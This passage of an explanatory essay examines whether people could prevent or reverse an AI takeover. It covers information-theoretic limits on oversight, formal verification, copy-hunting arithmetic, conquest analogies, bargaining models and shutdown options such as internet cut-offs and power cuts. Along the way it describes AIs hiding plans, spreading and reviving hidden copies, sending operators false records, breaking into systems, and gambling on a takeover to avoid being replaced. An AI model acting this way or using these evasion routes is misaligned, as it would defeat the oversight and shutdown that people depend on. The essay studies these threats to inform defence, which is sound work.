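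Conant and Ashby proved a more modest result, that the best simple regulator has one fixed response to each state of the system. They assume that the regulator can see the state, and that a good regulator makes the outcome as predictable as possible and is no more complicated than necessary. A regulator that sometimes gave two different responses to the same state would not meet this standard. If the responses led to different outcomes, choosing one of them every time would make the outcome more predictable. If they led to the same outcome, the second response would be an unnecessary complication.

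"Model" here means little more than that list of states and responses. A thermostat that turns the heating on below 20 degrees has a model in this sense, although the model includes nothing about the walls, the weather or the people in the house. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (2025) argues that the theorem's premises are highly unlikely to hold in real settings. *A "good regulator theorem" for embodied agents* (2025) proves a newer version, in which an observer can always *interpret* a good regulator as having beliefs about its surroundings, though a much simpler set of beliefs may fit just as well. Under either version, people would need to recognise the situations that called for different responses, which is hard if the AI is hiding them, but they would not need to understand everything a superintelligence thinks.

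### How much information does control take?

Ashby wrote that a system's "capacity as a regulator cannot exceed its capacity as a channel for variety", as *Core and Periphery as Closed-System Precepts for Engineering General Intelligence* (2022) quotes him. In *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control* (2000), Touchette and Lloyd put a precise limit on what a controller can gain from watching. They measure uncertainty about a system's state by its entropy, in bits, and prove that

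ΔH_closed ≤ ΔH_open + I(X;C)

ΔH_closed is how much a controller that observes the system can reduce that uncertainty. ΔH_open is the most it could reduce it without observing anything, and I(X;C) is the information it has gathered about the system's state. Each bit of information therefore lets the controller remove at most one extra bit of uncertainty. The proof treats the system, the controller and their surroundings as one closed whole whose total entropy can't change, so any extra order in the system must come from information the controller already had about it.

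Their simplest example is a switch that is equally likely to be on or off, and a controller that can either flip it or leave it alone. A controller that can't see the switch gains nothing by flipping it, since the switch is still equally likely to be in either position. If the controller can see the switch, it has one bit of information and can make sure the switch always ends up off.

If an AI is equally likely to have any of 16 plans, its overseers face 4 bits of uncertainty. If they learn one bit about which plan it has, and can only swap one plan for another, at least 3 bits remain, equivalent to 8 equally likely plans. If the number of equally likely plans doubled at every step whatever the overseers did, they would need at least one new bit per step to stop their uncertainty from growing. An AI that concealed its plans, or acted faster than anyone could follow, could keep them from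 getting that information.

But a controller that can force many states into one doesn't need to know which state the system is in. If the controller in the example could simply set the switch to "off", it would not have to look first. *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems* (2004), a longer paper by the same pair, compares this kind of control to a hand brake, which works the same way whatever the car is doing. Touchette and Lloyd's limit is therefore a strong reason to doubt that people could steer a superintelligence they barely understood, but a weak reason to doubt that they could stop one if they still had access to an off switch.

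Control also requires more than reducing uncertainty. A takeover might leave the future highly predictable, with the AIs making every decision. The future would then have low entropy in Touchette and Lloyd's terms, but people would not control it.

### The wider list of impossibility results

Mario Brcic and Yampolskiy collected many more such theorems in *Impossibility Results in AI* (2021). They sort them into five groups by the mechanism that makes something impossible: deduction, indistinguishability, induction, trade-offs and intractability. The halting problem belongs to the first group. Trade-off results show that certain desirable properties can't all hold at once. The best-known is the economist Kenneth Arrow's proof that no method of combining people's rankings of three or more options can satisfy all of a short list of reasonable conditions. Arrow's theorem is a problem for anyone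 who wants an AI to carry out humanity's collective wishes, but people can still agree that they want to be able to switch the AI off.

Brcic and Yampolskiy conclude that the deductive results rule out 100 per cent guarantees of security. They also warn that some of the theorems are too specific, or make hidden assumptions that limit where they apply. Many of the results rule out the same thing, a perfect and fully general method, so a longer list of them doesn't by itself make a stronger case. The intractability results may matter more in practice, because engineers can't solve a problem that would take more computing power than the Earth could supply, even if it is solvable in principle.

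### Could developers prove that an AI is safe?

Some researchers want to use mathematics to make AI safe. Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro argue in *Provably safe systems* (2023) that the only path to controllable general AI is to build systems with proofs that they meet human requirements. David Dalrymple and colleagues set out a similar programme in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024). In their programme, a world model describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect its surroundings, and a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier then checks a proof that the AI will meet the specification if the world model is right.

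The undecidability theorems don't rule this out, because the developers need a proof only for the system they build. The approach also partly answers Yampolskiy's claim that a controller must be as intelligent as whatever it controls. A short, simple program can check a proof, even though finding one may take genius. People could let a powerful, untrusted AI search for the proof, then reject anything the checker didn't accept.

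Proofs have become much easier to produce. In 2026, AI agents wrote machine-checked mathematical proofs so large that they would once have taken teams of specialists many years. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) predicts that coding agents will make formal verification, which uses mathematical proof to check software, practical for far more of the systems that AI runs on. Engineers might prove, for example, that an agent can operate only on approved machines, or that a process can't read files without permission. Such proofs would rule out whole classes of flaws that a hostile AI might exploit.

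Making proofs easier to produce doesn't settle what to prove. A theorem needs an exact statement, and nobody has an exact definition of "harm". The *Report on NSF Workshop on Science of Safe AI* (2025) warns that formal verification scales badly and often can't handle properties that have no mathematical form. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026), about AI that acts in the physical world, finds that limits on speed or location are relatively easy to specify, but that writing a correct specification is itself error-prone. It cites a case study in which GPT-5 usually wrote formal models with correct syntax, but it was unclear whether the models had the intended meaning. If an AI writes both the specification and the proof, a proof checker can confirm that they match without anyone knowing whether the specification is right.

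A separate difficulty is that a proof about software may depend on assumptions about the physical world. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) describes formal verification as giving a 100 per cent guarantee "given specified assumptions", and adds that current methods can't provide strong assurance about how the most advanced systems will behave. Suppose that before the winter lockout, the engineers had proved that the grid software would always obey a shutdown command from the control room. Even a flawless proof might not have helped them, because it assumed that they could get into the control room.

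Proofs are therefore most promising for small, well-defined barriers, such as access controls and the software that handles a shutdown command. A proof about one AI also doesn't limit other AIs built without such proofs. To address this, Tegmark and Omohundro propose proving properties of the hardware too, so that chips would run only under conditions people had set. People would have to install these chips before a takeover, since AIs that already controlled the chip factories could build chips without the restrictions.

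## Why might people be unable to regain control after a takeover?

No theorem proves that people could never win power back from AIs. The usual argument that they couldn't is a practical one, which combines six claims about an AI that has taken power:

1. It foresees attempts to stop it.
2. People can't easily detect or locate it.
3. It exists in many copies.
4. It acts faster than human institutions.
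5. People depend on the systems it runs.
6. It entrenches itself over time.

The first five claims explain why a given attempt to regain control might fail. But a takeover is permanent only if every later attempt fails too, so the argument for permanence depends mostly on the sixth claim. As *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* points out, even a long period without recovery doesn't prove that recovery is impossible. Anyone who calls a takeover irreversible has to explain what would keep preventing people from regaining control.

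### Foresight, hiding and speed

An AI that can anticipate a shutdown could take precautions, such as spreading copies of itself across the internet. *AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) contrasts this with an AI that can't reason about people's plans, whose owners would probably manage to switch it off because it wouldn't expect them to try. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (Druzin, Boute and Ramsden, 2025) adds that a superintelligence might hide its existence so that nobody would think of switching it off.

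An AI may foresee an attack and still be unable to stop it. For example, an AI that expects a power cut still needs another source of power. The first claim is therefore no reason to despair if people have a method that the AI doesn't know about or can't counter. They are more likely to have one before a takeover, because afterwards AIs that ran the phone networks and security cameras could discover most plans while people were still making them.

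An AI that rules openly can't hide its existence, but it might hide the machines it runs on. A large data centre uses as much electricity as a town, so it is hard to conceal from anyone who can inspect the power lines. A single copy on a rented server is much easier to hide. People's record of detecting AI misbehaviour is poor so far. Anthropic took seven months to find the Opus 4.6 break-in, even though the company saw no sign that the model had tried to conceal it.

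Goldstein's *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* suggests that AIs might make decisions in nanoseconds. Today's large models need seconds or minutes to work through a hard problem, but a parliament takes much longer to decide. People can reduce this disadvantage with automatic limits that cut off a system before anyone has worked out what is wrong. Speed would also help an AI less when it had to wait for ships, building work or factories. After a takeover, a resistance movement could spend decades preparing, but the AIs might need only minutes to respond once the movement acted.

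### Finding every copy

Suppose an AI runs as *n* copies, and searchers have a probability *p* of finding each one, independently of the others. Their chance of finding them all is *p*ⁿ. For 1,000 copies, that gives:

| Chance of finding each copy | Chance of finding all 1,000 | Average number missed |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 0.004% | 10 |
| 99.9% | 37% | 1 |
| 99.99% | 90% | 0.1 |

Druzin and colleagues compare an escaped superintelligence to a computer virus, which can survive almost any incomplete clean-up, because a single missed copy can multiply. If the number of copies doubled every day, one missed copy would become 1,024 in ten days.

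But searchers don't have to stop after one attempt. If they search every day and find 99 per cent of the copies each time, the average number left falls from 1,000 to 10 after the first search. Those 10 double to 20 by the next day, and the second search leaves an average of 0.2. With *T* days between searches, the AI loses ground on average only if

2ᵀ × (1 − *p*) < 1

If people search daily, they need to find just over half of the AI's copies each time, but if they search every ten days, they need to find more than 99.9 per cent. So an AI might survive even very thorough searches if it could stop people from searching often.

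The formula *p*ⁿ also holds only if the copies are independent, and copies of one model might not be. They could share a software flaw or a recognisable pattern of network traffic. If people had a 90 per cent chance of discovering a flaw that exposed every copy, they would have a 90 per cent chance of finding all 1,000. Finding them all would be practically impossible if the copies were independent and each had a 90 per cent chance of being found. Shared features can also help the AI. For example, repeating a search won't find the missed copies if they are all in a country that refuses to admit the searchers.

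Scarce hardware would help people more reliably. Hendrycks and colleagues compare AI chips to uranium, a scarce material that governments can track. If an AI could run only in 50 specialised data centres, a 99 per cent chance of finding it at each one would mean a 61 per cent chance of finding it at all of them. Any copies that searchers missed would have few places to spread, so they couldn't keep doubling.

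A copy of an AI model can survive without running, since it is a file that someone could keep on a disk. But it can't do anything until somebody loads it onto a powerful enough computer. People could regain control without deleting every copy, as long as they controlled those computers. This would become harder if new models needed less hardware, and very hard if the AIs already ran the chip factories.

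### Dependence and entrenchment

An organisation may have the legal authority and physical access to switch an AI off, but still be unable to function without it. In the winter lockout, a crowd might storm the power grid's control centre and then find that nobody there could run the grid by hand. The AIs wouldn't need to threaten anyone, because shutting them down would immediately cut power to the hospitals.

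People could regain control if they still had working alternatives to the AIs and the skills to use them. Chin and colleagues argue that people could recover from losing control only if they had systems at every relevant level that could absorb failures, reset and rebuild. One backup is often not enough. For example, a hospital generator can run for a few days, but not much longer if the AIs also schedule the fuel deliveries.

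If people depended on AIs, regaining control would bring hardship, but dependence alone would not make it impossible. People have endured terrible hardship in wars to get rid of foreign rulers. They might be less willing to do so under AIs that kept the shops stocked, particularly if they expected the revolt to fail.

A difficult recovery could become impossible if the AIs had time to entrench themselves. Over several decades, they might replace human repair crews with robots and build their own chip factories, while the last engineers who knew how to run the grid retired. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that AI surveillance could let a state establish an "unshakable totalitarian regime". An AI regime could use the same surveillance, and it would not face the succession struggle that often follows a dictator's death.

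Whether people could regain control depends heavily on whether their chances decline over time. If, to use invented figures, people had a 2 per cent chance of overthrowing the AIs every year, the AIs would have only a 13 per cent chance of lasting a century, and people would almost certainly win eventually. If the chance began at 2 per cent but halved every ten years, people would have only about a 26 per cent chance of ever winning, and most of that chance would fall in the first 20 years.

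People's chances of regaining control would not necessarily decline over time. The regime might split into factions, develop faults it couldn't repair, or put less effort into policing people. Nobody has observed an AI regime, so claims about how stable one would be over centuries are guesses.

### Gorillas and chess

Comparisons with less intelligent animals, such as the one in *Precedents for the Unprecedented*, are also relevant to whether people could regain control. Gorillas have never won back their forests by their own efforts. Mountain gorillas increased from a few hundred in the 1980s to more than 1,000 by 2018, but only because people decided to protect them. Similarly, people might do well after a takeover only if the AIs chose to let them.

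The comparison with gorillas leaves out several advantages that people would start with. People would have designed the AIs, could study how AI minds work, and would supply things that the AIs' industry needs. Gorillas have none of these advantages over people. Under a long AI regime, though, the AIs might stop needing what people supply.

Chess gives a more exact idea of what a large difference in skill can do. Under the Elo rating system, a player rated *D* points below an opponent has an expected score of

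1 ÷ (1 + 10^(*D*/400))

where a win counts as 1 and a draw as a half. A player who is 400 points weaker can expect about 9 per cent of the points, and one who is 800 points weaker about 1 per cent.

In chess, though, both sides start with equal forces. A grandmaster can usually beat the best chess program in a slow game if the program starts without its queen. Before a takeover, people would own nearly all the factories, weapons and computers, which might make up for a large difference in skill. After a takeover, the AIs would have the advantage in both skill and resources. The chess analogy is therefore a much stronger reason to doubt that people could regain control than to doubt that they could prevent a takeover.

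### Small forces that conquered empires

Daniel Kokotajlo, a writer on AI risk, argued in a 2020 essay that an AI might not need overwhelming strength to take over the world. He gave three examples from the early sixteenth century.

- **Hernán Cortés** landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men. Two years later he captured the Aztec capital, a city of more than 200,000 people, with about 1,000 Spaniards and at least 80,000 local allies.
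- **Francisco Pizarro** entered the Inca empire in 1532 with 168 soldiers. He took the emperor hostage and used him to give orders.
- **Afonso de Albuquerque**, usually with about a thousand Portuguese soldiers, had seized strategic ports around the Indian Ocean by 1513, sometimes from enemies who had more cannons than he did.

Kokotajlo thinks better technology explains only part of this. The invaders were also more experienced at conquest and good at exploiting local rivalries. He suggests that an AI takeover might likewise begin as a war between two groups of people, one of which has AI advisers. By the end, the advisers might be in charge, with their human followers putting down rebellions by everyone else. People trying to regain control would then have to fight other people as well as machines.

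Several readers objected that European diseases were mostly responsible for the conquests in the Americas. Kokotajlo replied that smallpox arrived after Cortés had killed the emperor and fled the capital, that it also killed Cortés's allies, and that disease played no part in Afonso's victories. He admitted that he was no historian, but after reading further he reported in *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors* that his overall opinion hadn't changed. Three successful conquests can't show how often a small force wins, so they are best read as evidence against the claim that a conqueror must begin with more power than everyone else combined.

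Past conquests offer less evidence about whether the conquered can recover. Manco Inca, whom the Spanish had installed as a puppet ruler, escaped and led a revolt that destroyed four columns of Spanish reinforcements. But he couldn't retake the capital, his followers lost heart, and he retreated. The Spanish completed their conquest in 1572, forty years after Pizarro arrived. The revolt came fairly close to success while the conquerors were still few and quarrelling among themselves, which fits the idea that people's best chance of regaining control from AI would come early.

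Many conquered peoples eventually regained independence. In the French colony that became Haiti, enslaved people outnumbered free people by roughly ten to one. They rose up in 1791 and declared independence in 1804, after yellow fever had devastated the French army and war with Britain had cut it off from help. Persia drove the Portuguese out of Hormuz, one of Afonso's ports, in 1622 with the help of English ships. India became independent in 1947, after the Second World War had exhausted Britain. Britain had always needed Indian soldiers and officials to run India. In 1961 India also took Goa, another of Afonso's conquests, from a much smaller Portuguese garrison.

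In these cases the conquered people remained numerous, and their rulers grew weaker or had powerful enemies elsewhere. The rulers often needed local labour, and the people they ruled could learn to use the same weapons. But independence didn't always restore what people had lost. Mexico broke away from Spain in 1821, but by then disease and forced labour had killed most of the original population, the Aztec state was long gone, and descendants of the settlers led much of the new country.

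Australia is a more discouraging precedent. *Precedents for the Unprecedented* compares a superintelligence to the British settlers who seized Aboriginal land, transformed the environment and treated Aboriginal values as negligible. The settlers came to outnumber the Aboriginal population many times over, and Aboriginal people have never regained control of the continent. AIs that relied on human workers would be like British officials in India, while those that could build their own workforce would be more like the settlers in Australia, and they would have no distant home country to return to.

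### What could help people win?

AIs that took over soon would need people to maintain their hardware. Chips eventually fail, and making new ones takes suppliers in many countries. One Dutch company, ASML, makes nearly all the machines that print the finest circuits. Salib and Goldstein argue from comparative advantage that AIs might leave people to maintain the server farms even if the AIs could do it better.

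People could threaten to withdraw this labour before or after a takeover. But the threat would work only if enough of them joined in and the AIs couldn't force them back to work. French planters depended completely on enslaved workers for about a century before the Haitian revolution, so being indispensable doesn't guarantee freedom. Once robots could do the repairs and run the chip factories, people would lose this leverage.

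A misaligned AI might have to attempt a takeover before it was sure of winning. Salib and Goldstein point out that a company would prefer an AI that shared 80 per cent of its goals to one that shared 40 per cent. An AI that expected its owners to replace it might therefore gamble on a weak plan. If the plan failed, people would have a warning and time to strengthen their defences.

Yann LeCun expects people to find countermeasures to new dangers, which is somewhat reassuring as long as the first serious takeover attempt fails. A more capable AI could better judge its chances of success, so it would be less likely to make an early mistake that warns people. Such warnings can help only before a takeover.

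**Help from other AIs.** As Koçak and colleagues reconstruct his argument, LeCun also expects people to have AI assistants that block manipulation by hostile AIs, much as spam filters block unwanted email. He thinks new methods will spread through the industry too quickly for anyone to keep a decisive lead. If he is right, people could defend themselves with many AIs nearly as capable as the hostile one. Those AIs would help much less if the hostile one were far ahead, or if they shared its flaws and joined it.

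An AI that helped people overthrow a hostile regime might end up replacing it, as the Spanish did in Mexico. The city of Tlaxcala helped Cortés defeat the Aztecs, but the Spanish later broke their treaties with their local allies and ruled them too. After a complete takeover, people might have no friendly AIs left, although a split among the ruling AIs could still give them a chance to regain control. Such a split might not be enough, since Pizarro's men fought a civil war while conquering Peru and still won.

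If Salib is right that AIs might avoid improving themselves because they couldn't be sure of a successor's goals, the capability gap between AIs and people would stay smaller for longer. But a misaligned AI could still make exact copies of itself, which would presumably share its goals. A more capable AI might also solve the alignment problem, and one that had already taken over could work on it for centuries. The smaller gap would therefore help people mainly before a takeover and in the first years after one.

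### Would both sides prefer a bargain?

Most conflicts don't end in war, because war destroys things that both sides want. Goldstein applies a standard model of this to AIs and people. Let *p* be the AIs' chance of winning a war, and *d* the share of all resources that the war would destroy. On average, war would leave the AIs with *p*(1 − *d*) of those resources and people with (1 − *p*)(1 − *d*). If each side has an even chance of winning and war destroys 20 per cent, each can expect 40 per cent. Any division that gives both sides more than 40 per cent is better for both than fighting.

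A bargain may be impossible if the two sides disagree about who would win. Suppose the AIs put their chance of winning at 80 per cent and people put their own at 70 per cent. The AIs will demand at least 64 per cent of the resources (0.8 × 0.8) and people at least 56 per cent (0.7 × 0.8), which adds up to 120 per cent. Goldstein thinks such disagreements are especially likely because AI capabilities are hard to measure, nobody has fought this kind of war before, and both sides have reasons to bluff.

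A shift in power can also prevent a deal, even if both sides agree about the odds. Suppose people have a 60 per cent chance of winning a war today but will have only a 10 per cent chance in five years. War today is worth 48 per cent of the resources to them. If they make peace, the AIs could later demand a new deal that leaves people with as little as 8 per cent. People therefore have a reason to attack now, and AIs that foresee this have a reason to attack first. Such a shift matters most before a takeover, because afterwards the AIs already have most of the power.

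War between people and AIs might also be hard to limit. In Goldstein's example, each side gets 0.4 if both fight a limited war and 0.1 if both fight a total war. If only one holds back, it gets nothing and the other gets 0.3. If a side thinks there is a probability *q* that its opponent will hold back, it does better by holding back only if

0.4*q* > 0.3*q* + 0.1(1 − *q*)

which means that *q* must be above one half. Human enemies can often guess where the other will stop because they recognise the same boundaries, such as a coastline or the taboo against using nuclear weapons. AIs might have no territory, cities or civilians of their own, so they would share fewer of these boundaries with people. A resistance group that blew up one data centre couldn't be confident that the AIs would treat it as a limited attack.

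Salib and Goldstein want to make peace more attractive by giving AIs some legal rights before any conflict begins. Under present law, an AI is property, and its owners can delete it at will. They argue that this creates a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, even though both would be better off at peace. A treaty wouldn't solve the problem, because if one side destroyed the other, nobody would be left to sue. Instead, they would let AIs own property, make contracts and sue for damage, so that billions of small trades would give both sides more to gain from peace than from war. They would not give AIs a right to improve themselves, to copy themselves without oversight or to have full privacy, since these could suddenly shift the balance of power or hide a shift from people.

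The model treats humanity and the AIs as two players, but some people might side with the AIs and some AIs with people. The proposal also needs courts that can enforce contracts against both sides. After a takeover, the AIs would decide which contracts to honour, so the proposal is mainly a way to prevent a takeover.

As the capability gap between AIs and people grew, people would get less from any bargain. If the AIs had a 99 per cent chance of winning a war that destroyed only 1 per cent of all resources, people could hope for a settlement that gave them between 1 and 2 per cent. Salib and Goldstein accept that an AI with unlimited power would have no reason to cooperate, but they think such an AI is a long way off. The AI could ignore the losses from war only if it had weapons that took few resources to make and use, killed people without damaging anything it valued, and worked too quickly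 for people to destroy those things out of spite.

A bargain would not necessarily return control to people either. It might give them land, food and freedom from interference while the AIs kept the power. Goldstein explains that an off switch would be particularly hard to obtain because AIs that accepted one would be weaker in every later negotiation. The AIs could offer people a generous share of the world's resources without taking that risk.

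## What could people do to regain control, and what would it cost?

If AIs that had taken power refused to accept an off switch, people would have to stop them by force. In practice, that means cutting them off from computers, networks and electricity, which people also need. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) offers a framework for doing this.

He adopts the definition of loss of control under which regaining it is either extremely costly or impossible, and treats the two cases as separate problems. If recovery is extremely costly, people need a plan for stopping the AI, removing it and rebuilding afterwards. If recovery is impossible, the only remedy is to change the world's infrastructure beforehand so that people could still stop the same AI, even if doing so caused terrible harm. During a crisis, people might not know which problem they had, since in both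 cases the AI would have survived every attempt to stop it so far.

Gruetzemacher also separates accidents from hostile acts. In an accident, AI systems might, for example, compete for money or electricity too quickly for anyone to intervene, without trying to defeat anyone. People can prepare automatic circuit breakers for this, like the rules that halt trading when a stock market plunges. A hostile AI would adapt to a fixed rule, so people would have to escalate in steps and keep each step in force until they were sure it had worked. Circuit breakers are cheap enough to install now, but escalation needs approval at the highest levels of government.

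| Class | What people restrict | Against a hostile AI | Against an accident |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | At most one data centre | Closer monitoring, isolating particular systems, using other AIs against it | Automatic kill switches, compulsory human checks |
| 1 | Some critical infrastructure | Splitting or shutting down networks, denying the AI computing power | National emergency shutdowns of AI systems |
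| 2 | Critical infrastructure almost everywhere | Shutting down power and factories | Simultaneous shutdowns in many countries |

Class 0 measures were enough to deal with the Claude break-ins of 2026. The higher classes target five kinds of infrastructure that an AI needs to operate worldwide: data centres, networks, robots, factories and power. Gruetzemacher lists them roughly in order of how much harm their loss would do to people. Class 2 measures would probably affect billions of people by interrupting medical care, food and water.

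After containing the AI, people would have to remove it before lifting the restrictions, or it could start again. In Gruetzemacher's example, an AI splits a copy of itself into pieces and hides them on people's devices, together with a small program that monitors the news. When the restrictions appear to be ending, the program revives the AI, which can now learn from its first failure. The surest remedy would be to keep the networks off until people had replaced the computers and network equipment. Gruetzemacher doubts that anyone would do this unless the damage was already close to existential.

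### When would a shutdown be worth the damage?

Gruetzemacher proposes that people use a class of measures only when the AI threatens to do about as much damage as the measures themselves would. But the alarm may be false, and the shutdown may fail. Let *q* be the chance that the alarm is genuine, *s* the chance that the shutdown works, *L* the damage it would prevent and *C* the damage it would do. On average, a shutdown is worthwhile if

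*q* × *s* × *L* > *C*

Suppose, using invented figures, that the alarm has a 50 per cent chance of being genuine and a shutdown has a 40 per cent chance of working. A shutdown is then worthwhile only if a hostile AI would do more than five times as much damage as the shutdown itself. If food stores and backup generators halved the shutdown's damage, and better switches doubled its chance of success, the threshold would fall to 1.25 times the shutdown's original damage.

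The formula is less helpful when the threat is a permanent takeover. *L* is then so large that the formula would justify cutting off a country's power on very weak evidence, and a government that followed it might cause several disasters in response to false alarms. Gruetzemacher wants extremely high confidence before anyone uses Class 2 measures, but he admits that people might not reach it in time.

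Lowering *C* is the least controversial part of the plan, because stores of food and medicine would help in other disasters too. Researchers have studied how to feed people after a global catastrophe, but Gruetzemacher says no state has acted on their findings. He also warns that cold countries could be especially vulnerable to losing their gas supply in midwinter, when the AIs in the lockout seized power.

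He hopes that such preparations would also deter AIs, since a shutdown is a more credible threat if people can survive it. This might deter an AI that was unsure of winning, but a more patient AI might first disable the switches, or wait until it no longer needed the infrastructure.

### Three last resorts

*Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), a RAND study, examines what the United States might do about an AI that had spread around the world and threatened humanity. It considers only measures that could have a global effect and that the country might carry out quickly and alone. Three seemed worth examining: electromagnetic pulses, an internet shutdown and specialised AI tools.

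**Electromagnetic pulses.** People could try to wreck the AI's hardware by exploding a nuclear warhead high above the ground. The explosion would send out a pulse that induces sudden voltages in wires and circuits. At its strongest, about 50,000 volts per metre, the pulse would put 500 volts across an antenna one centimetre long, which could destroy the small components connected to it.

A metal-clad building without windows weakens the field tenfold, and large data centres may offer similar protection. Each explosion would also produce a strong field over only about 100,000 square kilometres, roughly the area of Iceland, so covering a tenth of the world's land would take about 150 explosions, with pauses between them for the atmosphere to recover. Other nuclear powers might mistake the first few for the start of a nuclear war and retaliate.

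Even without retaliation, the pulses could cripple power grids, communications and computers that people would need to survive and to fight whatever was left of the AI. If the AI had shielded robots or backups, the pulses might harm people more than the AI. Vermeer concludes that they may not be a viable option. If people know which data centres the AI is using, cutting power to those centres would do far less harm.

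**Shutting down the internet** would stop an AI from spreading further and keep its copies from coordinating. Vermeer describes three ways to attempt it.

The first option is to disrupt the system that networks use to share routes for data. If all the largest network providers withdrew their routes at once, most of the internet would become unreachable. But most of these companies are probably outside the United States, and a capable AI might set up its own routes through smaller networks.

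The second is to disable the domain name system, which turns website names into numerical addresses. Its 13 root servers are run by twelve organisations, of which nine are based in the United States and the others in Sweden, the Netherlands and Japan. That makes it an easier target, although stored copies of the directory would keep many names working for about a day. More seriously, an AI wouldn't need the names that people rely on, because it could use the numerical addresses directly.

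The third is to disconnect the physical network. More than 99 per cent of internet traffic between continents travels through undersea cables, and a few buildings handle a large share of other connections. Disabling the 10 or 20 biggest exchange points and some groups of cables would probably disrupt most traffic. But there are more than 1,000 exchange points and 600 existing or planned cables, as well as satellites and private links, so some traffic would still get through.

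An internet shutdown could also disrupt banking, traffic control, emergency services and the systems that run factories and utilities. Copies of the AI would survive on the machines running them, and people would have to search for them without the internet. Still, a partial shutdown could help a great deal if it slowed the AI's spread, because searchers could then miss more copies in each search and still reduce the total number.

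**AI tools.** Vermeer considers two kinds of program that people could release against a rogue AI. "Digital vermin" would copy themselves onto as many computers as possible and use up the processing power the rogue AI needed. A "hunter/killer" AI would find the rogue AI's copies and delete them.

Digital vermin and a hunter/killer AI would both need to break into computers as skilfully as the rogue AI did, and people could lose control of either. Digital vermin might overload machines that hospitals or power companies depended on. Their designers could build in a kill switch, but the rogue AI might find it and use it to shut them down. A hunter/killer AI may be too weak to win if its makers restrict it tightly, but may become a second rogue AI if they don't. Its main advantage is that people could give it whole data centres to run on, while its target would have to find computing power wherever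 it could.

Vermeer thinks AI tools are more likely to work than the other two options, though they are also the most speculative. He suggests using the measures in layers, with electromagnetic pulses last. He concludes that existing tools would probably not stop an AI that had already spread worldwide, so people should concentrate on prevention and on planning with other countries beforehand. The study is a severe test because it leaves out everything that would need help from abroad or time to organise. It therefore provides little evidence about how well many countries might do if they had agreed in advance to shut down particular data centres together.

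### A rehearsal in Washington

People also have to identify the enemy before they can choose a measure. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes a RAND exercise that tested this. About 50 people, including serving officials, former deputy secretaries and policy analysts, played the senior committee of the US National Security Council in four two-hour runs.

In the first half, a cyberattack hit cars, drones, robots and water and power systems across the country, killing 26 people in Los Angeles. Nobody knew who was responsible. In the second half, set a week later, the committee learned that AI agents had carried out the attack by themselves. The agents had spread around the world, were taking over factories, and had not communicated with anyone.

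Participants could not settle who was behind the first attack, and almost everything else depended on it. An attack by China would be an act of war, and they wanted to prepare for a conflict over Taiwan, but if a rogue AI was responsible, they wanted China's help to lock down networks immediately. They could hardly prepare to fight China while asking for its help. A hostile AI would benefit from this uncertainty, and might plant evidence against a rival state to keep its enemies from working together.

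They also didn't know:

- which machines and infrastructure they should disconnect first, or whether anyone could disconnect them selectively;
- how much harm the emergency measures would do;
- whether more attacks were coming;
- what the AI wanted, or how to communicate with it;
- how the public would react.

In the two runs that discussed advice to the public, some participants thought civilians might have to destroy dangerous machines themselves, while others feared civilians would smash equipment the country needed for its recovery. No group settled the question. Participants did find some steps that made sense whoever the attacker was, such as isolating data centres the attacker might have broken into and protecting military communications. They also wanted to set up a private channel to China before any crisis.

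Many participants thought it might be nearly impossible to respond once the agents had spread so far. That opinion is weak evidence about real AIs, because RAND wrote the scenario and gave the agents their abilities. The exercise is better evidence about how prepared the government is, because people with experience of such decisions found that they had neither a plan nor a list of what to switch off.

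### Finding and switching off the hardware

A government could draw up that list in advance. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) assesses the tools a government would need. Barnett, Scher and Abecassis work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded. Their main aim is to let governments halt AI development before a disaster, but the same tools would help in an emergency.

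No technical obstacle prevents governments from tracking shipments of AI chips from the factory, inspecting data centres, and installing controls there, including switches that disable the chips. Moving the world's AI chips into a small number of registered sites would take considerable effort. Chips that securely report their own location, and reliable limits on what home computers can run, don't yet exist even as working prototypes.

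Barnett and colleagues think it would be fairly straightforward technically to shut down an AI that runs only in data centres, but they aren't sure anyone could shut down one that had spread to personal computers. Authorities might trace some copies through their internet addresses. They could also require proof of identity from anyone who rents computing power, opens an online account or looks for freelance work, which would make it harder for the AI to gain resources. These checks would have to be in place early, because an AI that already had money and human helpers could get round them.

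A data centre may be hard to switch off even when people know an AI is running there. In *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, published by Brown University, Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026) conclude that neither federal nor state officials in the United States could quickly and lawfully cut an escaped AI's electricity. They treat a power cut as the last of six steps, each of which might fail.

| Step | Who acts | Why it might fail |
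|---|---|---|
| Detect the problem | The developer or the firm using the AI | The AI hides what it is doing, or nobody is watching closely |
| Cancel its passwords and disconnect it voluntarily | The developer or cloud company | It has accounts that nobody knows about |
| Shut down the model | The developer | Copies are running on other people's machines |
| Shut down the building | The data centre's operator | The operator refuses, is out of reach or has lost control of its systems |
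| Force network companies to disconnect it | Internet and data-centre companies | One missed connection is enough, and the legal powers are untested |
| Cut off grid power | The utility or government | Backup generators take over, or the AI moves abroad |

Cutting grid power might not shut down a data centre. In two recent events, data centres lost their connection to the grid and kept running on backup power. Colgan and colleagues think a court order would be the most realistic way to stop the AI if the companies involved wouldn't act voluntarily, though getting one takes time.

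They argue that a shutdown would be most useful against a moderately dangerous AI on hardware that people can identify. In their example, a mid-sized firm adapts a licensed model for cyber operations and runs it in rented space. Over several weeks, the AI breaks into hundreds of organisations, including hospitals, and sends its owner false records to hide this. The original model's developer can't turn the AI off because the licence gives the developer no control over the adapted version.

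Several of the six steps might fail for the same reason, because a hostile AI could hide its activity, deceive its operator and frighten its developer's lawyers all at once. Running a model takes much less computing power than training it, so an AI could run at more sites, and smaller ones, than those that could have produced it. A power cut probably won't work if the AI can move to a new site faster than people can detect it and order the cut.

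### Defences based on physical limits

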